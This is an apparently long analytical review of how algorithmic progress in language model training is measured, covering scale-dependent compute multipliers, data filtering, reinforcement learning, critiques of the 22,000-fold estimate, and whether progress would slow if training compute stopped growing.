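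Their own estimate of 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention is also shaky. The lower figure comes from a 2019 model that matched the best previous one at predicting text from Wikipedia while using half the parameters and taking 0.55 units of time per training step instead of 1.33. They multiplied the two advantages, 2 and 2.4. But a model with half the parameters already takes less time per step, so this probably counts the same saving twice. The time alone gives 2.4. The upper figure averages a ninefold speedup in the forward pass and a sixfold speedup in the backward pass, which are also gains in time.

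Multi-query attention is an even clearer case. Attention uses several heads in parallel, and each head normally stores its own two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which are used in processing later tokens. In the multi-query version, all heads share one set of keys and values, so the memory needed to store them is divided by the number of heads. In the 2019 experiments that introduced it, training took 13.0 microseconds per token, against 13.2 for ordinary attention, and translation quality was nearly identical. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 1.439 against 1.424, a difference of 0.01 in loss. The training multiplier was therefore about 1 or a little less. Generating text, however, was 12 times faster, at 3.8 microseconds per token against 46.

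Josephson points out that researchers first tested the method on small models, where memory was not a constraint, so its benefit was not obvious. It became standard in several large models once memory did matter. The benefit does depend on scale, but on the size of the deployed model and the length of the passages it handles. The method saves hardly any training compute at any size, so it has no compute multiplier that grows.

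### Data filtering: a gain that shrinks

Developers filter out web documents that look useless for training, such as lists of links, machine-made text and pages in other languages. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a carefully filtered dataset called DCLM-Baseline was up to ten times as efficient as older datasets in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

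The remaining 1% is 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 190 billion parameters, which takes about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with more compute has to repeat the text, loosen the filter or enlarge the model beyond its best size. At some point, unfiltered text should become the better choice, unless the text that filters remove harms the model.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied data filtering at a reduced scale in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept half of the sample and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%, or 14 million tokens. They then trained models of 15 million to a billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped, and measured the loss on three collections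 of cleaner text.

The smallest model always did better on text from the looser filters than on the full sample, even after 100 billion training tokens. But for models of 330 million parameters or more, the full sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached this point earlier. The full sample went from worst to best as compute grew, when ranked by the best loss at each level of compute.

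A filter's compute multiplier over unfiltered text is therefore above 1 in small runs, falls to 1 at the crossing, and keeps falling. Once the model has learned all it can from the filtered text, further compute doesn't lower the loss, and the multiplier is effectively zero. The test also probably favours the filters, since the loss is measured on text similar to what they keep.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the sample. Strings of random letters barely affected a large enough model trained for long enough. Such a model even benefited from extra web pages with the words in random order, presumably because it could still learn which words appear together. The same junk did lasting damage to models of 15 million parameters. These results suggest that a larger model can learn to separate poor text from good, which makes a human-designed filter less necessary.

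But for anyone who can choose from the whole web, unfiltered text overtakes filtered text only at far more compute than current training runs use. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law for the compute at which unfiltered text overtakes a filter called RefinedWeb. For the full 240 trillion tokens, the law gives about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the 10²⁶ that Forethought takes as the size of current runs. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP that made ten passes over all the text would train a model of about 70 trillion parameters. The projection extrapolates the sample size by a factor of 24,000, so the true crossing point could be some orders of magnitude higher or lower.

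Filtering still helps at current compute budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models of several sizes, trained on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, did much better on eight common tasks when a filter chose the tokens than when they were chosen at random. This doesn't conflict with Mohri and colleagues, because filters work best when there is plenty of text to choose from and training is limited, as in this experiment.

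The best data filter should get looser as training runs get larger, long before compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP. If a developer keeps the same strict filter while scaling up, it will help less and less. Measured against unfiltered text, this shrinking gain would look like negative algorithmic progress, just as a gain that grows with scale looks like new discoveries.

### Newer optimisers

There is little evidence on whether the saving from the optimiser Muon holds in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Chen and colleagues cite a 40% saving, and the NanoGPT speedrun's methods have been compared at two model sizes, but neither result is a good guide at that scale. The speedrun comparison also cannot separate Muon's effect from those of the many other changes.

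An optimiser's saving can also appear to change with scale only because its best settings change. In Tian and colleagues' experiments with mixture of experts, each tenfold increase in compute raised the best batch size by a factor of 2.3 and lowered the best learning rate by 30%. A researcher who tunes two optimisers on a small model and uses the same settings on a larger one may find that the gap between them grows or shrinks only because the settings no longer suit the model. Testing Muon properly would mean tuning both optimisers at several compute budgets, as Porian and colleagues did for Chinchilla scaling.

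### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

The gains discussed so far come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since about 2024, developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. A program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. Forethought says this is probably the largest single source of improvement in AI performance in the last few years.

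Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that already happen. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it solves 57% of problems at least once. With a 0.1% chance, it solves only 0.8% of them, and nearly all of the compute produces attempts with nothing to reinforce. A better pretrained model therefore makes every hour of reinforcement learning more productive, and below some level of ability the method hardly works. Developers can partly get around this with easier problems, so the threshold depends on the tasks as well as the model.

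Comparisons across model sizes also suggest that reinforcement learning works better at scale. Forethought's 2026 essay reports that, in several studies, reinforcement learning on small models levelled off at a much lower performance than on larger and longer-trained ones, and that without enough scale it did not teach a sufficient variety of behaviours. The essay calls this suggestive and says that there is no conclusive evidence. A lower plateau is also weak evidence of scale dependence, because small models generally perform worse. To test for scale dependence, we would need to know how much extra pretraining compute would match the gain from reinforcement learning at each model size, which the plateaus don't show.

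According to Forethought, no one has a clean formula for this comparison. One obstacle is that pretraining loss, the measure behind all the multipliers for architectures and data, is the wrong measure here, because reinforcement learning trains models to solve problems, not predict web text. Researchers would have to compare task scores instead, but a model with pretraining alone may never match a reasoning model's score, which would leave the multiplier undefined.

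Another is that reinforcement learning comes last, and its effect depends on the choice of data, pretraining and an intermediate stage of training that come before it. An experiment that varied only model size would have to hold these constant or retune them at every size. Forethought adds that the main value of reinforcement learning is probably how well the skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Earlier comparisons of algorithms offer little help, since Gundlach and colleagues and Josephson both leave out reinforcement learning.

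The best-known estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues cite from Ho and Berg (2025), is that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute. It covers only models available in 2025, so it does not show whether the gain would be smaller in a smaller model or larger in a later one.

This gain also increases the compute needed for each answer, because a reasoning model writes out long working first. Suppose a reasoning model has 100 billion active parameters, took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and writes 5,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, an answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. A conventional model of equal ability might take 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, have 300 billion parameters and write 500 tokens per answer, which takes 3×10¹⁴ FLOP. The reasoning model saves 9×10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses an extra 7×10¹⁴ FLOP per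 answer, so the saving is gone after about 130 billion answers.

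## How much of the measured historical progress came from growing compute?

The 22,000-fold saving comes from a statistical fit to published results. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild it from their own measurements and got a 3,360-fold saving by 2023, with 88% of it (in logarithms) from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. By the same fits, growth in compute supplied roughly 40% to 60% of the gain, depending on the starting budget. That share is below 88% because the transformer would have saved a lot of compute even if budgets had never grown. The 3,360-fold figure depends heavily on the LSTM's uncertain exponent, but the 88% depends on it much less.

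### Where the 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they evaluated themselves. Each result was a loss on one of three standard test texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. For about 230 of the models, they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They used at most three models from any one paper because results from the same paper tend to be similar.

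They then fitted a scaling law in which the passage of time acts like extra parameters and extra data:

L = P/(N·e^(nt))^α + Q/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better algorithms increase effective parameters and effective data. The formula omits an irreducible loss term because the data barely constrain it. The fit gave α = 0.068 and β = 0.040, with n about 0.06 and d about 0.90. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the natural logarithm of effective compute grows by 0.96 a year. Effective compute therefore doubles every 8.7 months. Refitting on resampled data gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

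The 22,000 figure is what Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation of this rate from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 rather than 2012 because the earliest model whose training compute they knew is from 2014. Ten years at 8.4 months per doubling gives about 20,000-fold, and the ends of the interval give about 340-fold and 100-million-fold. They also report that no pair of models in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

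### What happens when researchers fit progress against time

Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to the way economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, so underestimating compute's contribution overstates algorithmic progress.

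In the MIT experiments, the exponent relating reducible loss to compute was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer. If every developer switched from the LSTM to that transformer, never improved it, and multiplied their compute by 4.1 each year, their reducible loss would fall by about 12% a year. A researcher who assumed the LSTM's exponent would expect a fall of only 9%, and would have to conclude that algorithms were becoming 59% more efficient every year, even though the transformer had not changed.

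Ho and colleagues' preferred fit is open to this error because it uses a single α and β for all architectures. A separate fit added a term for the transformer, but that term could only lower the loss by a fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6%. At 10²² FLOP, this is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 6.6 (interval 3.2 to 28). (The figure of about 60 that others attribute to them comes from a 2020 comparison of translation models, which they cite.) The MIT estimate at a similar amount of compute is 352. The comparison is loose because the non-transformer models in Ho and colleagues' data included many types besides LSTMs, but a fixed percentage cannot capture a lead that grows faster than their shared exponents allow.

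Estimates can also make the opposite error and credit model size with gains that came from algorithms. Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models and divided the improvement among its causes, using a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer, they attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and 21% to better algorithms. If the MIT fits are right, the change of architecture deserves much more than 21% of the credit.

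The same paper includes two checks on whether the transformer caused the apparent pace. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before, while other cutoff years made little difference, as one would expect if the transformer were responsible. But with all transformers removed from the data, the central estimate was still a doubling every 8.8 months. That would be strong evidence against the MIT explanation if the estimate were precise, but its interval is so wide that it includes no progress at all.

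Overall, they found that larger models and datasets produced 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms produced 5% to 40%. The MIT work examines how much of the part credited to algorithms also depended on scale.

### Selection bias

The fit would have a separate problem even if every gain were scale-invariant. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that it treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. In fact their algorithms differ, and developers choose how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The size of a model or dataset may therefore be correlated with the unobserved quality of its algorithms.

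The direction of the bias depends on the correlation. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. It overstates progress if developers with better algorithms use less data because they need less to stay ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

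To estimate the real bias, Whitfill compares the fitted β of 0.04 with a value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make the estimated rate about nine times too high. He calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

The ninefold figure is almost certainly too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one, which is less than the 7.9-fold gain that the MIT group measured directly on small models. The figure is also inconsistent with Whitfill's own simplified model, in which the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss must equal β times the growth of the data, plus the algorithmic term. His simulation results imply that datasets grew about 2.6 times a year, or 0.95 in natural logarithms, so the fitted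 values give a fall of 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.036, or about 0.07 a year. With a β of 0.37, data growth alone would produce a fall of 0.35 a year, so algorithms would have had to get much worse every year to cancel most of it.

The small β more likely comes from leaving out the irreducible loss. By Chinchilla's formula, a model of Gopher's size trained on 300 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.0, of which only 0.25 depends on the amount of data. If the fit doesn't separate out the irreducible loss, the formula's data exponent of 0.28 looks like 0.035. The omission would shrink the yearly improvement in about the same proportion, so the ratio between the yearly improvement and β would hardly change. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because fits that included an irreducible loss produced similar exponents. They preferred the explanation that most of their models fall in a range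 of compute where different scaling laws look alike.

Selection bias therefore adds uncertainty in both directions, but no good estimate of its size exists. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, called the objection potentially devastating in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. According to the essay, Whitfill also found an error in the study's code. Correcting it barely changed the central estimate of threefold progress a year, but the interval, recalculated with updated data, now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

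### The MIT reconstruction

Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problems of published data by multiplying gains they measured in experiments or took from other studies. The current version of their paper gives these components for a budget of 1.3×10²² FLOP. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Component | Gain | Share of the 3,360 | Share of the 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
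| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 72% | 59% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% | 13% |
| Scale-invariant gains | 2.6 | 12% | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | | 19% |

The first two rows multiply to about 1,309 and make up the 88%. If the total also included the unexplained factor of 6.5, the scale-dependent share would be 72% if that factor were entirely scale-invariant and 90% if it were entirely scale-dependent.

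Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the missing factor could come from better data, better tokenisers, an error in the exponents or many small innovations that they did not study. But the factor may need no explanation, because their total is within the original uncertainty. It corresponds to growth of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, or a doubling every 11 months, and the original interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months. The size of the factor also depends on the start date. They treat 22,000 as the gain since 2012, while Ho and colleagues counted from 2014. Doubling every 8 months for the eleven years from 2012 would give a gain of about 93,000, which would make the missing factor 28.

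The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. This revision is small compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation.

### How much the total depends on one exponent

To test the extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents 25% larger and 25% smaller, which changes one exponent by only about 0.006. Other researchers' transformer exponents on similar text differ by more than twice that amount.

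The effect depends on what else is held fixed. Keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changing only the slope from there gave totals from 485 to 35,860. Keeping the constant A in the formula R = A·C^(−a), where R is the reducible loss, gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million.

The second range is much wider because its calculation also changes the predicted loss at budgets the group tested. With A fixed at 39.7 and the exponent raised from 0.067 to 0.0735, the formula predicts a loss of about 4.5 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas the original fit gives 5.3. An error that large would be obvious in the data, so the range from 485 to 35,860 is the better guide. It includes the estimate from published results, but its lower end is 1/45 of that estimate.

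The scale-dependent share is much more stable than the total. If the scale-invariant gains stay at a factor of 2.6, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 85% of a total gain of 485 on a log scale, and 91% of a total gain of 35,860. Changing the irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 also matters much less than changing the exponent gap. But neither test accounts for the possibility that the LSTM's loss curve bends at larger scales, or that a better recipe would have made it steeper. Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT paper shows "conclusively" that past progress was biased towards large scales, but that is too strong a claim to base on fits to models with under 30 million parameters.

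### What algorithms would have gained at a fixed budget

The 88% is the share of progress that came from methods whose advantage varies with compute. Not all of that progress depended on growing compute, because these methods also have an advantage when compute is small. To find out how much growing compute added, we need to estimate how much the same inventions would have saved if compute had stayed fixed.

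The table does this using the published fits for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, with the same value of 2.6 for scale-invariant gains. The doubling times are for the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

| Compute held at (FLOP) | Transformer's gain | Total gain | Months per doubling | Share of the 2023 gain due to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 | 36 | 25 | 56% |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 | 160 | 18 | 38% |
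| 10²⁰ | 280 | 730 | 14 | 20% |
| 1.3×10²² (actual 2023 budget) | 1,400 | 3,600 | 11 | 0% |

The total in the last row differs slightly from 3,360 because the published exponents are rounded. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a smaller total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 20-fold. They note that this is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would give over ten years. So a researcher with a small budget throughout the decade may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

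Forethought quotes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025 from the earlier version of the MIT paper. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months. Growth in compute therefore accounts for about half of the gain on a log scale.

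Switching from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. Without that switch, the gain is close to the 2.6-fold scale-invariant gain, which over eight years is about one doubling every six years. The 13-month doubling time is therefore an average over a period that begins just before the largest known improvement. It would be a poor forecast for any period without another improvement of that size, and the 7-month figure would be a worse one.

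These comparisons also assume that researchers with fixed budgets would have found the same methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such researchers might have found different methods, better suited to small runs.

### The choice of reference algorithm

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, one a year, identical in design but trained with ever more compute. Relative to LSTMs, the compute multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year. Relative to dense transformers, it stays at 2 and the rate of progress is zero, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain from mixture of experts.

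The first figure reflects the same effect as the 59% in the earlier example, under slightly different assumptions. The zero depends on the assumption about mixture of experts. If the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute as Tian and colleagues measured, the same models improve by about 15% a year relative to dense transformers. Compared with a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, they would appear to improve quickly at large budgets and hardly at all around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

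All of these rates can be correct, because they measure different things. The rate against the LSTM measures how much worse off a developer would be if they had never adopted the transformer, and no such developer exists. The natural reference for predicting a developer's gains next year is the method in use today. Gundlach and colleagues stress that one could be certain of measuring exponential progress against a fixed old algorithm and still make no progress relative to current models. This goes further than the usual warning that past trends may not continue, because here the measured trend would continue.

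The estimate from published results implicitly uses the typical model of some earlier year, scaled up with a fitted exponent that mixes architectures, as its reference algorithm. It is therefore hard to say which of these rates the estimate should match.

### Was it better data instead?

The 3,360 figure leaves out data quality. If the factors that Gundlach and colleagues used for small models (3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers) also applied at 2023 budgets, the unexplained factor would fall from 6.5 to about 1.4. They chose the modest factor of 3 because most older web datasets were within threefold of each other in a large comparison. They acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more, and cite *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han.

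The 2024 fit seems to support this view, because it attributes nearly all progress to data (a rate of 0.90, against 0.06 for parameters). But Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether developers had better data or made better use of the same data, and neither rate on its own is statistically distinguishable from zero. Anson Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the progress to parameters, while the total stayed fairly stable.

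The case that better data contributed to progress is stronger for performance on tasks than for loss. The Epoch AI essay summarises Beren Millidge's point that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. One way to improve training data is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

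Savings of this kind hardly affect the 22,000, which comes from loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text up to 2023, but they do affect estimates that use benchmark scores. They also depend on the compute used to train the larger model, which the 3% excludes. If the best small models improve because the large models used to train them have improved, then some of the apparent data progress is uncounted growth in compute.

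In the essay's comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the knowledge test MMLU. A comparison of pretraining compute and MMLU scores suggests progress of two to five times a year. Because both models are transformers trained with about the same compute, neither the transformer's lead over the LSTM nor growth in compute can explain the difference in scores. Chinchilla scaling and mixture of experts explain some of it. Data and later stages of training probably explain much of the rest, although developers can also tune models to do well on familiar benchmarks.

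### Is the eight-month figure an artefact?

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact" of the method used to estimate it. He reasons that researchers mistook the transformer's widening lead over the LSTM for new inventions. His argument relies entirely on the MIT paper, so it is not independent evidence.

Byrnes was also puzzled that the MIT group could account for nearly all of the measured progress while leaving out methods that let models handle longer passages. He thought these methods were important but could not quantify their effect. The current total is lower, so they could account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer passages may have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. If so, some of the unexplained factor could come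 from models seeing more context when they predict each token.

Byrnes's second argument concerns the higher rates that people inside AI companies report. Dario Amodei has guessed that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that part of this is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though overall the company has only added chips and is using them as well as before. Multiplying this gain by the growth in compute counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes admits he is guessing that Amodei counts this way.

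As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small public training program whose model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests that this drop could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. But the example does show that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen fast even without the gains from replacing LSTMs with transformers, since GPT-2 was already a transformer.

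Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure for loss, saying that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The estimated saving in FLOP over the same period, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, is only about 30-fold. Training time can fall that much more than FLOP if developers use faster chips and keep them busier. Only the 30-fold figure, which is a doubling about every 17 months, is comparable with a compute multiplier.

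In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho is less dismissive than Byrnes. He still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. But he finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both contributed, but he is not sure that either explanation accounts for the numbers.

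He objects to the MIT explanation mainly because it extrapolates so far, but he also points out that models improved a great deal in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent pretraining methods can't explain that, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. The account by Gundlach and colleagues is compatible with this because it ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining compute. They say that reinforcement learning and later scaling recipes for mixture of experts may have scale-dependent effects of their own.

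## Would algorithmic progress slow if training compute stopped growing?

Gundlach and colleagues warn that energy constraints, chip shortages or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. Progress measured against an old method such as the LSTM would certainly slow, because part of it comes from the transformer's advantage growing with each larger training run. But no developer is still choosing between the two, and that part is already zero when progress is measured against today's methods. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would improve only through new methods. The few comparisons at roughly fixed compute suggest that new methods, including better use of data, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.6 to 5 a year. Nobody has measured how much more slowly new methods would arrive if training runs stopped growing.

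### Two reasons why a multiplier grows

Suppose a developer keeps improving its methods and also trains with more compute each year. Its compute multiplier over a fixed reference algorithm then grows for two reasons. Better methods raise it even at an unchanged budget. A larger budget raises it even with unchanged methods, if their lead over the reference depends on scale. When the multiplier goes as C^s, the two effects combine as

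yearly growth of the multiplier = G·g^s

Here G is the factor by which new methods improve efficiency each year at unchanged compute, and g is the factor by which compute grows each year. When compute stops growing, g is 1, so g^s is 1 for any value of s. G can stay above 1, although the plateau may lower it indirectly because researchers need compute to find new methods.

In the MIT fits, the 2017-style transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, where C is training compute. When compute grows 4.1 times a year, the multiplier grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or 1.59, so an unchanged transformer shows 59% yearly progress against the LSTM. All of that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. For mixture of experts, the law from Tian and colleagues gives a power of about 0.10, which amounts to 15% a year at the same rate of compute growth.

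Compute could also slow down without stopping:

| Yearly growth of training compute | Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM | Multiplier of mixture of experts over a dense model | Reducible loss of the 2017-style transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× (historical, notable models) | +59% | +15% | −12% |
| 2.6× (all AI chips sold, year to mid-2026) | +37% | +10% | −8% |
| 1.41× (Moore's law) | +12% | +4% | −3% |
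| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Moore's law row would apply to a developer whose spending stopped growing but who kept replacing old chips with better ones.

### Counting the loss once

The last column of the table shows how much a developer would lose on a compute plateau if it kept the same methods. That loss already includes the 59%, so adding the two would count the 59% twice.

If a developer never improves the 2017-style transformer but increases training compute 4.1-fold a year, the model's reducible loss falls 12% a year. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss, effective compute rises 6.5-fold a year (4.1 × 1.59). An LSTM's reducible loss falls more slowly with compute, so the 6.5-fold rise gives the same 12%.

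A forecaster who puts the 6.5-fold increase into the transformer's curve gets 15% a year, which is too high because it counts the transformer's steeper curve twice, once in the exponent and once in the multiplier. A forecaster who removes the growth in compute and then removes the 59% algorithmic progress as a separate loss makes the same error and overstates the effect of a plateau. For a developer who already uses transformers, the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is part of the return to compute that a plateau removes.

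Scale dependence still matters for methods that developers have only just found or will find soon. Suppose that next year someone discovers a method that is twice as efficient as today's best at 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lead that grows with compute as C^0.33. After two more years of historical growth in compute, the lead would be about fivefold. If compute stopped growing, the lead would stay twofold. The size of this loss depends on how steeply the leads of new methods grow with compute, and the gap between the LSTM and the transformer is weak evidence of that.

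### Measuring a year's progress at last year's compute

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay for Forethought, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependent gains make past progress a biased guide to progress at fixed compute. But he argues that the bias in the figures AI companies use is probably small. He asks whether AI systems could keep improving AI software with hardware fixed, but his argument applies to any plateau in compute.

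He illustrates the bias with made-up figures for mixture of experts. Suppose it gives a gain of 1.1× in small runs but 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that discovers it early, scales up a thousandfold and then attributes the full 4× to the method has included years of compute growth in its estimate of algorithmic progress. If compute had stopped growing, the company would have gotten only the smaller gain. The bias is smaller with measured figures. The law from Tian and colleagues gives multipliers of about 7 at 10²² FLOP and 14 at 10²⁵, so the error would be a factor of two.

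In another invented example, Davidson has a company compare one year's model with the previous year's methods. The company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3×10²⁵. It calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it also uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ to match it.

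| 2026 methods trained with | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5× |

The company would report a gain of about 3×, while 2.5× is the right figure for a year without growth in compute.

The correction is small because the two budgets differ by only one year's growth in compute. The transformer's lead over the LSTM doesn't affect it, since the methods of both years include the transformer. Davidson's figures imply a lot of scale dependence, with the gain from a single year's new methods growing as C^0.26, not far below the C^0.33 for the transformer against the LSTM. If that gain grew as C^0.33, the corrected gain would be 2.3×. But if the reference algorithm stayed the same for ten years while compute tripled each year, a multiplier growing as C^0.26 would rise about 18-fold without any new discovery.

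Whether the correction matters depends on how the figure is used. Growth of 3.3× a year means doubling every 7 months, while 2.5× means doubling every 9 months, so algorithmic progress in this example is about a quarter slower than the company would report.

The plateau itself would slow progress by more than that. Measured against the 2025 methods, the company's effective compute rises tenfold in a year. On a logarithmic scale, 48% of this rise comes from added compute, 40% from better methods at fixed compute, and 12% from the extra gain of running the new methods at a larger scale. On a plateau, only the 40% would remain, and most of the slowdown would come directly from the missing compute.

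### What the small correction assumes

Davidson is guessing that companies calculate the rumoured gains of tenfold a year by comparison with recent methods. The correction would be larger if a company kept comparing against the same method for several years. His argument also doesn't support the estimates outsiders make from published models, and many of those estimates pool results over a decade.

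The calculation also requires extrapolating the old methods' scaling curve far beyond the largest run that used them. In the example, the company trained its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP, so the figure of 10²⁶ is a tenfold extrapolation. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, as for the modern transformer in the MIT experiments, gains of 3.3× and 2.5× differ by only 2.7% in reducible loss. A slight bend in the old curve or a wrong value for the irreducible loss could therefore hide or exaggerate the correction.

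A harder problem is that the procedure takes the 2026 methods as given. Researchers found those methods using the experimental compute of 2025 and 2026, and chose them because they worked well in a run of 3×10²⁵ FLOP. If compute had plateaued, researchers would have had less of it for experiments and probably made fewer discoveries. But they would also have looked for methods that work best at 10²⁵ FLOP, and some of those might beat the 2026 methods at that scale. So the 2.5× figure measures how well one year's methods would do at the previous year's budget, which may differ from the rate at which researchers would find methods during a plateau.

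Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the data that would settle this. The most useful data would be the loss each year's methods reach at several compute budgets, including the previous year's largest. Companies would also need to name the reference algorithm for each multiplier they report, and give separate figures for pretraining and later training. A developer that tests new methods in small runs before scaling them up probably has much of this data already.

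*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a November 2026 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the loss of the company's base models (models after pretraining, before any further training) and proposed the measure as an industry standard. GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If the two models predicted the same text with the same tokeniser, the ratio of their pretraining compute would be the compute multiplier between their methods. For example, if GPT-5.5 had needed a third of the compute, its methods would have a multiplier of 3. Without the compute figures, the losses can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

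### Progress at fixed compute

No large developer has spent years at constant compute, so the evidence is indirect. The longest series comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed fell 1.61-fold a year between GPT-2 in 2019 and the 2026 records, with model size and data held constant. It finds no speedrun method whose gain clearly depends strongly on scale, so a compute plateau would not affect most of these gains.

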